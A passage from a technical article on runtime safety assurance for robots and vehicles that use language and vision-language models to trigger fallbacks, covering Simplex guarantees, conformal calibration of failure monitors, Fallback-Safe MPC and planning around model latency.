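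This argument does not use the value of m, so the guarantee holds even if the model is badly wrong, an attacker controls it, or it outputs random numbers. The model can only take command away from the advanced controller.

Wan and colleagues state the general principle. An unverified component does no harm to the guarantee by narrowing the set of commands that a verified check allows, but it does if it can waive the check, for example by reporting high confidence. They also prove a bound for the case where the machine estimates its state from noisy sensors. The probability of a violation is at most

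Γ + Σεₜ + η,

where Γ is the chance that the true state ever leaves the estimated range, εₜ is the chance that the check itself makes an error at step t, and η is the chance that the design-time proof does not apply. With an exactly known state and a deterministic check, as in classic Simplex, only η remains. The bound stays the same if someone replaces the component that proposes commands in the middle of a run, even with a hostile one. The same reasoning lets an operator update a semantic trigger without repeating the state-based proof, as long as the trigger can only narrow the choice.

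The proof has conditions that are easy to violate in practice. One is that the controller that takes over must be proven safe from the current state. This matters when a slow reasoner chooses among several fallback maneuvers, because R is the recoverable region of only one baseline controller. A robot with enough room to brake may not have enough room to swerve into the next aisle. Each maneuver i needs its own recoverable region Rᵢ, and the decision module should start maneuver i only if x is in Rᵢ and otherwise run the default baseline controller.

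Every return to the advanced controller also has to pass the verified test. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies this rule to a system with a neural network as the advanced controller and a certified decision module. The condition for returning control to the network may be stricter than the test for taking it away, but never looser.

For example, the warehouse robot starts braking 1.05 m from the wall, and one period later it is 0.86 m away and moving at 1.8 m/s. If the model now outputs 0 because it detects no danger, the robot still continues to brake and stops in time, because the verified test requires 0.99 m at this speed (0.18 m for another period at 1.8 m/s and 0.81 m to stop). If the model's output alone could return control, the advanced controller might hold the speed for another period. The robot would then be 0.68 m from the wall, still need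 0.81 m to stop, and hit the wall at about 0.72 m/s.

The guarantee also requires that the model reach the motors only through the decision module, and that the module never wait for the model's answer. If the module pauses for two seconds while a language model generates its answer, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the answer is correct.

A robot can stay in R and still behave badly. If the model reverses its decision every second, the robot could stop and start all day without ever leaving R. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) notes that there has been little analysis of the stability of systems in which a language model triggers changes of mode.

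### Why the guarantee still doesn't cover semantic hazards

The proof holds for every possible behavior of the model, including outputting 0 forever. In that case, the design acts exactly like classic Simplex, which would land an air taxi on a roof whether or not the roof is on fire. The guarantee therefore does not ensure that the taxi avoids fires.

The gap comes from the specification, since engineers computed R from a safe set defined only in terms of x. During a controlled descent into the flames, x stays in R and every step of the proof is correct. The baseline controller might also be the one that carries out the landing.

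Designers can sometimes add the missing requirement. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing runtime filters mostly check for collisions and locally feasible maneuvers. Its framework also checks whether a command leaves the car able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. These are still conditions on quantities the car tracks, and designers had to think of them in advance.

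For hazards outside the specification, Wan and colleagues' second theorem shows how much better logic could achieve with the same information. Let p be the chance of allowing a landing on a burning roof, and q the chance of refusing one on an intact roof. Let δ measure how well the available observations separate the two cases, from 0 if they look statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. (This is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of observations.) Every possible decision rule then satisfies

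p + q + δ ≥ 1.

If the module receives only position and speed, it cannot distinguish a burning roof from an intact one, so δ = 0. A rule that blocks 99% of landings on burning roofs must then block at least 99% of landings on intact ones.

A semantic trigger raises δ. In Sinha and colleagues' air-taxi test, GPT-4 with chain of thought flagged 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. If a decision module received only these yes-or-no answers, δ would be 0.89 − 0.10 = 0.79, so p + q would have to be at least 0.21. Switching whenever the model flags an anomaly already achieves that minimum, with p = 0.11 and q = 0.10. Verified logic behind the trigger could lower one error rate by raising the other, but could not reduce their sum.

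The theorem still leaves other ways to be safe. Operators can forbid actions that would be dangerous in either case, such as landing on roofs, or rule out the hazard beforehand by using only pads with fire detectors.

### Letting the model set the parameters

The verified test can account for some dangers if it is given the right number. For example, if a model recognizes that the warehouse floor is wet, the decision module can assume the weaker braking of 1.5 m/s² and switch below 1.53 m instead of 1.2 m.

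*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to driving in bad weather. Every two seconds, a vision-language model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and artificial lighting from the front-camera image. A fixed table converts the surface label into a friction coefficient μ (0.8 for a dry road, 0.4 for a wet one and 0.2 for snow), and the other labels give a visibility score. These numbers define an envelope of permitted commands, and an MPC controller chooses freely within it twenty times a second.

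Part of the envelope is a limit on the total force the tires can transmit. If a_x is the braking or forward acceleration and a_y the sideways acceleration in a curve, then √(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A car that brakes hard therefore has less grip left for steering. Another limit keeps the lane, and a third sets the minimum gap to the car ahead:

d = vρ + ½āρ² + (v + āρ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L) + Δ.

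Here v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, ā its greatest acceleration during that time, and b its braking deceleration, which is μg up to the limit of the brakes. The car ahead drives at v_L and brakes at no more than b_L. The extra margin Δ grows as speed increases and visibility worsens. Apart from Δ, the formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that guarantee a car will not cause a collision if the rules' worst-case assumptions hold.

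Any controller that stays inside the envelope meets these limits, but they protect the car only if their values are right. A lower μ tightens all three limits, so the friction part of the guarantee still holds if the model mistakes a dry road for a snowy one, but not if it makes the opposite mistake. At 90 km/h, braking takes about 40 m with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and about 159 m with 0.2, if tire grip is the only limit. In a curve, assuming 0.8 when the true value is 0.2 would permit twice the speed at which the car can hold the road.

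Yang and colleagues showed the effect of such an error in CARLA simulations. They compared the full system with a version whose parameters stayed fixed at the values for a dry road in clear daylight, as if the model always gave those labels.

| Successful runs on snow | Full system | Parameters fixed at good conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No car ahead | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Car ahead brakes to a stop | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |

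In the failed runs, the car with the fixed parameters steered or braked harder than the snow allowed and left its lane. The full system completed all 198 of its runs, which included dry and wet roads as well as snow. On snow without a car ahead, it averaged 44 km/h because it slowed before curves.

These results depend on a model that was almost always right. The group used an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. Training it for this task raised the share of test images in which it got all four labels right from 43% to 98%, and the trained model identified the road surface correctly 99.4% of the time. But the test images came from the same simulator as the training images, and real snow looks different. The accuracy figure also treats mistaking a dry road for snow the same as mistaking snow for a dry road, although only the second is dangerous.

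A change of road surface is a further difficulty. The rule for the minimum gap does not contain the command, so if the label changes from dry to snow while the car is following at a dry-road distance, no command can satisfy the rule. The car needed the larger gap before it reached the snow. Each test scenario had a single road surface, so the experiments did not test this transition.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* rates adjusting a certified controller's parameters as the best trade-off between guarantees and capability, because designers can explicitly bound the model's influence. The protection depends on where they set those bounds. If the friction coefficient μ can never exceed 0.8, no surface label can make the envelope too loose for a dry road. To get the same protection on snow, designers would have to cap μ at 0.2, and the car would always drive as if on snow. Driving any faster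 requires trusting the model when it labels the road as less slippery. No value of μ can represent a burning roof, so a robot that may meet such hazards still needs a trigger for its fallback.

### Adding up the remaining risk

Consider a robot with an added trigger that meets a semantic hazard which would cause harm if the advanced controller continued. Provided some fallback could still avoid the hazard when it appeared, and the robot carries out the chosen maneuver as proved, harm requires at least one of four errors:

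- **Missed hazard:** the fast detector never flags the scene.
- **False all-clear:** the slow reasoner cancels a justified alarm, either before the fallback starts or while the hazard is still there.
- **Late answer:** the answer is right, but it comes after the last moment at which a fallback could have avoided the harm.
- **Wrong fallback:** the robot switches in time, but the chosen maneuver does not avoid the hazard or leads into another one.

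The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. So, given that the robot meets such a hazard,

P(harm) ≤ p_miss + p_clear + p_late + p_wrong.

If the assumptions of the state-based proof can fail as well, their probability is another term in the sum. The following numbers are invented.

| Error | Invented probability per hazard |
|---|---|
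| Missed hazard | 5% |
| False all-clear | 4% |
| Late answer | 2% |
| Wrong fallback | 6% |
| Upper bound on harm | 17% |

If one mission in a thousand meets such a hazard, about 100 of every 100,000 missions will meet one, and on average at most 17 of those 100 will end in harm. Halving the misses lowers this 17% bound to 14.5%, and halving the wrong fallbacks lowers it to 14%. In Christensen and colleagues' harbor test, the best model chose an unacceptable path in 32% of the scenes. Replacing the invented 6% with that figure raises the bound to 43% and makes the choice of fallback by far the largest source of risk.

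Laboratory error rates can be used in this sum even though testers usually measure each stage separately. For example, they typically measure a slow reasoner's false all-clear rate on scenes already selected as anomalies. In operation, the reasoner can make this error only on scenes the fast detector has flagged, so the share of all hazards it wrongly clears cannot exceed the measured rate, provided the test scenes resemble the ones the robot will meet.

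The bound does not require the errors to be independent, which matters because they often share a cause. If the object detector leaves a fire out of its description, the fast detector may miss the fire, and the slow reasoner may cancel an alarm raised by something else in the scene. For the same reason, checking a scene repeatedly helps less than independent checks would. If a trigger misses 5% of dangerous images, its probability of missing twenty in a row is higher than 0.05²⁰ when all twenty show the same fire from the same angle.

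*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes a related point about robots that plan with a learned world model: a separate safety layer matters most when the planner and the world model share an error. Suppose that an advanced controller misjudges 1% of scenes and a trigger misses 5% of dangerous ones. If the errors are independent, both fail together in 0.05% of scenes. If both components use the same vision model, they could fail together in as many as 1% of scenes, and the trigger would then catch none of the controller's errors.

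### Is a learned switch worth having?

When a landing pad is on fire and there is no fire sensor, a classic Simplex architecture has no way to detect the hazard, so even an unreliable detector can help. With the invented numbers above, the classic architecture would let all 100 hazards lead to harm, and the added trigger would prevent at least 83 of them on average. The trigger does not reduce state-based safety, and Wan and colleagues' inequality shows that better logic cannot replace the information it provides. Ferrando (2025) likewise argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that language models could help runtime monitors anticipate violations and handle uncertainty, while acknowledging that the models make errors and lack formal guarantees. Yang and colleagues' runs on snow are the best evidence here that a model's reading of a scene can prevent accidents when it acts on a running controller,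 but they covered road conditions in a simulator, not open-ended hazards.

A learned switch puts an unverified component among the parts that the safety case relies on. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that foundation models should not be among those parts. In their view, a model may suggest requirements or describe the scene, but verified logic should decide how much authority the advanced controller has. They add that a threshold tuned on test data is useful evidence but not a formal guarantee.

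An added trigger meets this demand for position and speed, because the state-based proof does not rely on the trigger. For semantic hazards, Zheng and colleagues' own architecture has the same problem, because learned perception builds the explicit description of the world that its verified monitor checks. They point out that if the description leaves out a pedestrian, later reasoning can be formally correct about a world that doesn't exist. A monitor that checks for fires would still depend on a learned model to put the fire into the description.

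The more serious objection in practice is that a trigger can change how people use the robot. Suppose an operator without a trigger flies only to inspected landing pads and meets 10 hazards in 100,000 missions, and all 10 cause harm. With the trigger, the operator starts flying to any roof and meets 100 hazards in the same number of missions. If the trigger misses 17% of them, the upper bound, 17 missions could end in harm instead of 10. If the operator stayed with the inspected pads, the same trigger would reduce the harmful missions from 10 to fewer than 2 on average. An operator who expands service because of the trigger therefore needs a reliable figure for how often it fails.

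## Can the chance of a missed switch be bounded?

The chance of a missed switch can be bounded if engineers have recorded enough cases in which a switch was needed and future cases resemble them. *Conformal calibration* uses recorded examples to set a detector's threshold so that the chance of one kind of error has a proven upper bound. It works for any detector that outputs a score.

### Calibrating on recorded failures

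Suppose a detector gives every scene an anomaly score, and engineers have its scores for 19 scenes in which the robot should have switched. They set the threshold at the lowest of these scores, and the detector fires at or above it. The detector misses a twentieth dangerous scene only if that scene scores lower than all the others. If the twenty scenes come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a miss is 1 in 20, or 5%. With N recorded scenes and the threshold at the k-th lowest score, the chance is k/(N + 1).

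*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to robot warning systems. The argument requires only that the scenes are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The bound holds even if the detector's scores are random numbers. Such a detector would miss only 5% of dangerous scenes, but it would also fire in 95% of harmless ones.

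The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 scenes the engineers could have recorded. An unlucky set puts the threshold too high. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* that the miss rate for a single set follows a known distribution. With 19 scenes, there is a 14% chance that the true miss rate is above 10%. Engineers who want 90% confidence that their particular threshold has a miss rate of at most 5% need 45 scenes. Luo and colleagues consider the average guarantee more useful to a single driver than to a company with a large fleet, because the driver will rarely meet more than one such situation, while the company could see many warnings fail together.

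### A fallback that works without perception

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) combines this kind of calibration with a planner to get a guarantee for the whole robot. The method is for robots that need a neural network to estimate part of their state, such as a drone that finds its position with a camera. In unfamiliar conditions the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong, which violates the classic proof's assumption of an accurate state. The designers choose how large an error the planner must tolerate, and anything larger counts as a *perception fault*. Raising this limit makes the robot switch less often but operate more cautiously in normal conditions.

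After a fault, the robot has only its simpler measurements, such as its speed. The fallback maneuver therefore has to reach a *recovery set*, a set of states the robot can safely stay in using those measurements alone. For example, a drone that has landed in a field doesn't need a camera to avoid collisions. But if it drops as soon as its camera fails, it may land on a road.

To prevent this, Fallback-Safe MPC computes two plans at every control step. The normal plan uses the camera to pursue the task. The fallback plan uses only the reliable measurements and must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps without leaving the safe set, whatever the disturbances and tolerated perception errors. Both plans must start with the same command, which the robot carries out.

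If the monitor fires at the next step, the robot follows the rest of the fallback plan, which it computed before the fault. Otherwise it plans again. A valid fallback plan always exists, because the robot could follow the rest of the old one and then stay in the recovery set. By induction, the robot stays safe as long as the monitor fires no later than the first perception fault.

Two drone simulations, both with a perfect monitor, showed why the robot has to prepare its fallback in advance. In one, the camera failed during a landing. The drone with Fallback-Safe MPC aborted the landing and climbed away, while a drone whose planner assumed reliable perception crashed. In the other, the drone had to cross a busy road where it was not allowed to land. It kept a landing area on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it found a trajectory for landing on the far side. A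 drone that looked for a fallback only after its camera failed had to crash-land on the road.

### Why only the first fault counts

A real monitor can miss faults, so the group calibrated theirs on recorded runs. But consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so a hundred bad frames from one rainstorm contain little more information than a single frame, and the argument about ranks doesn't apply to them.

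The planner's safety proof only requires an alarm by the time of the first fault, so the group took one score from each recorded run that had a fault, the score at the first faulty frame. These scores are independent because the runs are. In a new run, a switch is missed only if the monitor raises no alarm at any frame up to and including the first faulty one. The chance of that is at most the chance of no alarm at the first faulty frame alone, which calibration limits.

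For a run that has a fault, the result is

P(missed switch) ≤ δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV(P, P′).

- **δ** is a tolerance that the designers choose. (It has nothing to do with the δ in the previous section's inequality.)
- **|A|** is the number of recorded first faults. The term 1/(|A| + 1) allows for rounding, because the miss probability can change only in steps of that size.
- **TV(P, P′)** is the total variation distance, from 0 (same distribution) to 1 (no overlap), between the recorded faults and those the robot will meet.

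The robot stays safe for the whole run with a probability of at least 1 minus this sum.

### How many recorded faults are enough?

If the last term is zero, the designers can keep the sum at 10% by setting δ to 0.1 − 1/(|A| + 1). The monitor would fire all the time if δ were zero or less, so |A| must be greater than 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. The same calculation works for other targets.

| Highest acceptable chance of a miss, per fault | Recorded faults needed |
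|---|---|
| 10% | at least 10 |
| 5% | at least 20 |
| 1% | at least 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | at least 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | at least 1 million |

These are minimums, and a monitor that only just meets them may raise too many false alarms. Luo and colleagues found that about 1.5 times the minimum number of examples keeps false alarms low in practice, which means about 30 examples for a 5% target. They also proved that any rule that only ranks a new score among the recorded ones has a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (T + 1)ε, where T is the number of recorded faults and ε is the miss limit. With 50 recorded faults and a 1% miss limit, such a rule raises false alarms in at least 49% of safe cases.

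The table gives chances per fault, and most missions have no fault. If one mission in a thousand involves a hazard, an operator who accepts one miss in a million missions needs a miss probability of 1 in 1,000 per hazard, so about 1,000 recorded hazards would be enough. But recording them would take about a million missions. If hazards are rarer, fewer examples are needed, but each takes proportionally longer to record. Operators can avoid the wait by staging or simulating hazards, but if those differ from real ones, the total variation term is no longer zero.

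### The taxiing experiment

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone tested the complete method in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. An aircraft taxied at about 5 m/s and had to stay within 6 m of the runway's center line. A neural network trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. An error of more than 1.3 m or 7 degrees counted as a perception fault. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The anomaly score came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The autoencoder had also learned only from clear mornings, so it reconstructed unfamiliar scenes poorly.

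Visibility stayed good in about two-thirds of the runs. In the others, it began to deteriorate after 13 to 19 seconds because of one of seven disturbances, such as darkness, rain or snow, each with a random severity. The group used 100 runs for calibration, in which a supervisor with access to the aircraft's true position triggered the fallback at the first fault. They then tested the calibrated monitor in 900 new runs.

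The measured miss rate stayed below the bound at every tolerance the group tried, and the false alarm rate was close to zero even with the bound at 5%. With the bound at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. The group also calculated that over 80% of the runs in which the monitor stopped the aircraft would have ended in failure without the fallback, so fewer than 20% of the stops were needless.

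This is good evidence that the calibration works when its assumptions hold. But the sample was small. Only about a third of the calibration runs had poor visibility, so those runs probably supplied around 33 faults, enough for a bound of 3% but not 1%. The weather in the test runs came from the same distribution as in the calibration runs, so the total variation term was zero by design. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the monitor would work under a kind of disturbance missing from its records.

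### Thresholds set on normal data

AESOP's fast detector and the system by Ganai and colleagues both set their thresholds from normal or safe scenes. These thresholds limit false alarms but do not bound the chance of a missed switch, because the calculation includes no dangerous scenes. In AESOP's CARLA test, for example, the Mistral and MPNet detectors had the same false alarm rate, but MPNet missed about six times as many anomalies. Sinha and colleagues left precise guarantees on either kind of error to future work.

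Most newer failure detectors for learned robot policies have the same limitation. Many monitor *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *SAFE* (2025) records a failure score throughout successful runs, then sets a time-varying threshold that at most a chosen share α of new successful runs will cross. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *FailureSpot* (2026) also calibrate on successful runs.

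*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) has the simplest version. It sets the alarm threshold at the highest score seen in 19 successful runs, so a new successful run has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm. The arithmetic is the same as for 19 recorded failures, but it bounds the chance of a false alarm rather than the chance of a missed switch.

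Details of the calibration can weaken even this guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction for small samples, so it describes its error level as approximate. *ReAP* (2026) calibrates two monitors separately, one for present failures and one for predicted failures, and raises an alarm if either fires. In the worst case, the overall false alarm rate is the sum of the two monitors' rates.

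Another way to handle correlated frames is to use a *sequential test*, which keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow while everything is normal. If everything stays normal, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the example of a robot that sometimes ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted.

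Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a surprise should be at most 10% at each step, whatever happened before. The monitor multiplies its total by 3 after a surprise and by 7/9 otherwise, so the average factor is at most 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. For a false alarm limit of 5%, the monitor fires when the total reaches 20. Three surprises in a row are enough, since they raise the total from 1 to 27.

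The monitor can check the total after every frame without pushing false alarms past the 5% limit, but that limit does not cover missed switches. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses this kind of repeated checking to detect when a camera loses track of an object, and *E-valuator* (2025) uses it to check the work of AI agents.

### Detectors with a bound on misses

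Feldman and colleagues bound the chance of a miss. A person watches recordings or simulations of the robot and stops each run when it first becomes unsafe. The system stores the state at that moment and later raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a calibrated distance of a stored state. With N stopped runs, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee without raising an alarm all the time is 1/(N + 1), or about 4% for 25 runs.

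The person's judgment replaces the numerical definition of a fault, so the records can include dangers that no written rule covers, which makes the approach well suited to semantic triggers. If engineers calibrated AESOP's fast detector on scenes people had labeled dangerous, they could bound the missed hazards, the first term in the previous section's sum. The false all-clears, late answers and wrong fallbacks would still need their own bounds.

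Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set limits on both misses and false alarms. Their detector, VLA-TuG, uses the internal activations of a vision-language-action model. An alarm after the failure has begun counts as a miss, because it comes too late to prevent anything. The calibration tests a range of thresholds on recorded successes and failures, and accepts only those with strong statistical evidence that they meet both limits. With 90% confidence, every accepted threshold meets both. If no threshold passes, the method reports that it cannot support the limits.

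The group tried this on simulated manipulation tasks, which they split in 14 different ways into familiar tasks, used for training and calibration, and new ones. The table shows the strictest limits on misses that passed in at least half of the splits. The measured rates are averages over the splits that passed.

| Limit on false alarms | Limit on late or missed alarms | Divisions that passed | Late or missed, familiar tasks | Late or missed, new tasks |
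|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 7 of 14 | 61% | 73% |
| 20% | 65% | 7 of 14 | 42% | 63% |
| 30% | 55% | 7 of 14 | 32% | 49% |
| 50% | 35% | 10 of 14 | 16% | 22% |

On familiar tasks, the limits on misses and false alarms both held in every division that passed, but they are far too loose for a safety function. Even with false alarms allowed in half of all successful runs, the detector could miss up to 35% of failures and stay within the guarantee. With false alarms limited to 10%, no limit on misses passed. The scores of successful and failed runs overlap too much for both error rates to be low, and recording more runs would not remove the overlap. Each calibration set already contained 92 to 120 failures, roughly enough to support a 1% miss limit if false alarms didn't matter.

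For comparison, the group also calibrated thresholds only on successful runs. On familiar tasks, these thresholds met their false alarm targets in only 57% to 71% of the divisions, and Podolinsky and colleagues warn that such methods can give a false sense of safety. But the methods guarantee the false alarm rate only on average, and the average was close to the target, at 19% for a target of 20%. On new tasks, it rose to 37% because the calibration data no longer matched the test data.

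### Hazards unlike any on record

The total variation term matters most for semantic hazards. Suppose 20% of the hazards a robot will meet are of kinds missing from its records, and the rest follow the recorded distribution. The term is 0.2, so the bound on misses can't fall below 20%, even with a million recorded faults. If all the hazards are new, the term is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

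AESOP's designers built it for such cases, which they describe as "unlikely to have been recorded before". Operators can't measure the term in advance because they have no examples of the hazards they failed to foresee. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone acknowledge that it can't be tightly bounded without further assumptions. Their method is best suited to changes that operators expect and can sample. For example, if an airline trains an aircraft on American runways and then moves it to Europe, it can carry out trial runs there and calibrate on the faults. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds deliberately altered runs to its training and calibration data to prepare for change, which helps to the extent that the alterations resemble what the robot later meets.

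The monitor may still work when the bound fails. It acts only on the score, so it can detect a new hazard that looks unlike the recorded ones, as long as the new hazard scores as high. If a detector gives burning and flooded landing pads similar scores, a threshold calibrated on floods will also detect fires. This is the best reason to hope that foundation models will make calibration more useful, since their broad training may let them recognize hazards that the robot's operators never recorded.

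Engineers can test that hope by leaving one kind of hazard out of the calibration and measuring how often the detector misses it. Podolinsky and colleagues ran a test of this sort for ordinary manipulation failures, using new tasks. The limit on misses held in 57% to 90% of the divisions that had passed, and the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86%, depending on the limits chosen. Scores can also shift when nothing is dangerous, as CLIP's did on unfamiliar roads. Raising the threshold in response reduces false alarms, but the bound on misses no longer holds unless the recorded hazards still support the new threshold.

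## How can a robot keep its fallbacks reachable while the model is still thinking?

A slow model can choose the right fallback too late for the robot to use it. Suppose a delivery robot is driving along a corridor at 2.5 m/s toward two parking bays, one on each side, with their entrances 5 m ahead. It can stop at the entrances and turn into either bay, but it can't reverse. Something unfamiliar appears, and a language model takes three seconds to decide that the robot should pull into the left bay. By then the robot has driven 7.5 m and passed both bays.

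The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time needed to diagnose a problem may cause the collision that the diagnosis should prevent. According to the survey, monitors based on large models make about one decision per second, which is too slow for fast-moving hazards.

### A speed limit for waiting

Let d be the distance to the last point from which every fallback is still reachable, in this case the entrances to the bays. The latency bound K is the longest time the robot allows for an answer. If the robot holds its speed v while it waits and then brakes with deceleration a, it can still use either bay only if

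vK + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

With d = 5 m and a = 2 m/s², the highest permitted speed falls quickly as K grows.

| Longest wait K | Highest constant speed | Where a wait of this length comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.5 m/s | an instant answer |
| 1.5 s | 2.4 m/s | the value assumed in AESOP's simulations |
| 4.3 s | 1.1 m/s | the value used in AESOP's drone flights |
| 18.9 s | 0.26 m/s | GPT-4's average answer time with chain of thought, measured for AESOP |

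When the wait is long, the stopping distance hardly matters and the speed limit is close to d/K. Better brakes then make almost no difference, but a model that answers twice as fast nearly doubles the limit. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) made a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model about 50 times faster, mainly by storing its weights with fewer bits. It then answered in about half a second, which would raise the limit in the corridor from 0.2 m/s to 3.6 m/s. However, the choice of number format is critical, because with a different compressed format the model caught only 10.6% of the anomalies.

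Newer models can be slow because many write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planned for a simulated lunar rover and took a median of 16.1 seconds per call. The simulation stopped the mission clock during each call, so the results do not show what happens to a rover that keeps moving.

The speed limit assumes that the robot does not react to the alarm until the model's answer arrives. If it starts slowing at the alarm, it can drive faster beforehand. With K = 4.3 s, braking gently at 0.5 m/s² during the wait raises the permitted speed from 1.1 to 2.2 m/s. If the robot brakes fully at the alarm, it can approach at 4.5 m/s and still stop in front of the bays, however long the model takes.

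Stopping at every alarm works well for a robot that can safely stand still and rarely meets anything unfamiliar. But a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, a car stopped in a highway lane is in danger, and a robot that halts for every unfamiliar but harmless object wastes a lot of time. These robots need a planner that slows them only as much as needed to keep their fallbacks reachable.

### How AESOP plans

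Sinha and colleagues' planner for AESOP uses model predictive control. At every control step, it computes a *nominal trajectory* toward the robot's goal and a *recovery trajectory* for each fallback it keeps open. Each recovery trajectory must end in that fallback's recovery set.

Write Y for the fallbacks that the planner is keeping open, Zᵢ for the recovery set of fallback i, and H for the number of steps in the planning horizon. Trajectory 0 is the nominal one. On trajectory i, the planned state and command k steps ahead are xᵢ(k) and uᵢ(k), and f is the model of the robot's dynamics. The planner minimizes the cost of the nominal trajectory, subject to these conditions:

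- xᵢ(0) is the robot's current state, and xᵢ(k+1) = f(xᵢ(k), uᵢ(k)), for every trajectory.
- All planned states are in the safe set, and all commands are within the robot's limits.
- xᵢ(H+1) ∈ Zᵢ for every fallback i in Y.
- uᵢ(0) = u₀(0) for every fallback i in Y.
- uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for all fallbacks i and j in Y during the first K steps.

The condition uᵢ(0) = u₀(0) extends the shared first command of Fallback-Safe MPC to several fallbacks, so each step toward the goal is also the first step of every recovery. The fallbacks don't constrain the nominal trajectory after that step.

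The last condition applies only to the recovery trajectories. While the model is running, the robot doesn't know which fallback it will need, so its commands have to keep all of them reachable. After K steps the recovery trajectories may separate, and each has the rest of the horizon to reach its own recovery set. In the corridor, both trajectories would slow down before the bays, then one would turn left and the other right. K has to be less than the horizon, since otherwise one sequence of commands would have to end in both bays at once.

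What the algorithm does with these plans depends on whether there has been an alarm and whether the model has answered.

During normal operation, the planner picks a set Y of fallbacks for which the problem has a solution and sends the first nominal command to the motors. In one of the simulations, it tried different combinations of at least two fallbacks and picked the feasible one with the lowest objective value. If the fast detector fires, the algorithm starts the slow reasoner and gives it the fallbacks in Y at that moment to choose from.

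While the robot waits for the model's answer, the planner keeps Y fixed. At k steps after the alarm, it solves the same problem with K − k shared steps and a horizon of H − k steps, because the deadlines for the answer and for reaching the recovery set don't change. For example, with steps of 0.1 s, K = 15 and H = 40, the planner has 5 shared steps and a horizon of 30 steps left one second after the alarm. The robot still carries out the nominal plan's first command, so it keeps heading for its goal as far as the fallbacks allow, though in practice it usually slows down.

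If the model chooses a fallback, the planner drops the other plans and steers the robot into the chosen recovery set within the remaining horizon. If the model dismisses the alarm, the robot returns to normal operation.

### What the theorem proves

Sinha and colleagues prove that three properties hold if the planning problem has a solution at the start. The robot always stays in the safe set and within its command limits. At least one fallback is feasible at every step. And if an alarm at step t leads the model to choose a fallback, the robot is in that fallback's recovery set from step t + H + 1 onward.

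The proof is another induction over control steps. During normal operation, the argument is the same as for Fallback-Safe MPC. The robot can follow the rest of an old recovery plan and then stay in the recovery set, because the set is *control invariant*, meaning that from every state in it, some command keeps the robot inside.

While the robot waits for the model's answer, both the shared part and the horizon get one step shorter with each time step. The rest of each old plan therefore meets the new conditions exactly, so every fallback offered to the model remains available. Once the model answers, the robot can follow the rest of the chosen plan until it reaches the recovery set, and then stay there.

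Before an alarm, this reasoning guarantees only that one fallback stays reachable. If two recovery plans share their first 15 commands, they share only 14 once the robot has carried out the first, but the next planning problem requires 15 again. A plan for a single fallback doesn't have to match another plan, so it always stays feasible. The robot may therefore lose fallbacks as it moves, and if only one is left when the alarm comes, the model can choose only between that fallback and carrying on. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that several simple fallbacks stayed available throughout their experiments.

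Similarly, when the model dismisses an alarm, in general only one fallback is certain to remain, because the plans may have used up their shared steps during the wait and be about to separate. Sinha and colleagues write in the proof that the planner can keep the same set of fallbacks, but this isn't guaranteed in general. The limit matters if a second alarm soon follows a false one.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The planner's equations must describe the robot exactly, and the robot's measured state must be exact. The group's earlier Fallback-Safe MPC was less strict on both points. The recovery sets must also be invariant, which is easy to justify for a drone on the ground but harder for one hovering in wind. The fast detector has to fire, the model has to answer within K, and the computer has to solve the planning problem at every step.

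Even when all of this holds, the theorem shows only that the robot reaches the recovery set the model chose, which may be the wrong one. Of the four errors that can lead to harm from a semantic hazard, the planner handles only a late answer, and only if the alarm comes early enough and the hazard does no harm during the wait. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same "Verification Gap" across the field: planners often have formal guarantees against physical hazards, but the evidence that a system interprets a scene correctly is mostly empirical.

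### The simulation with 500 runs

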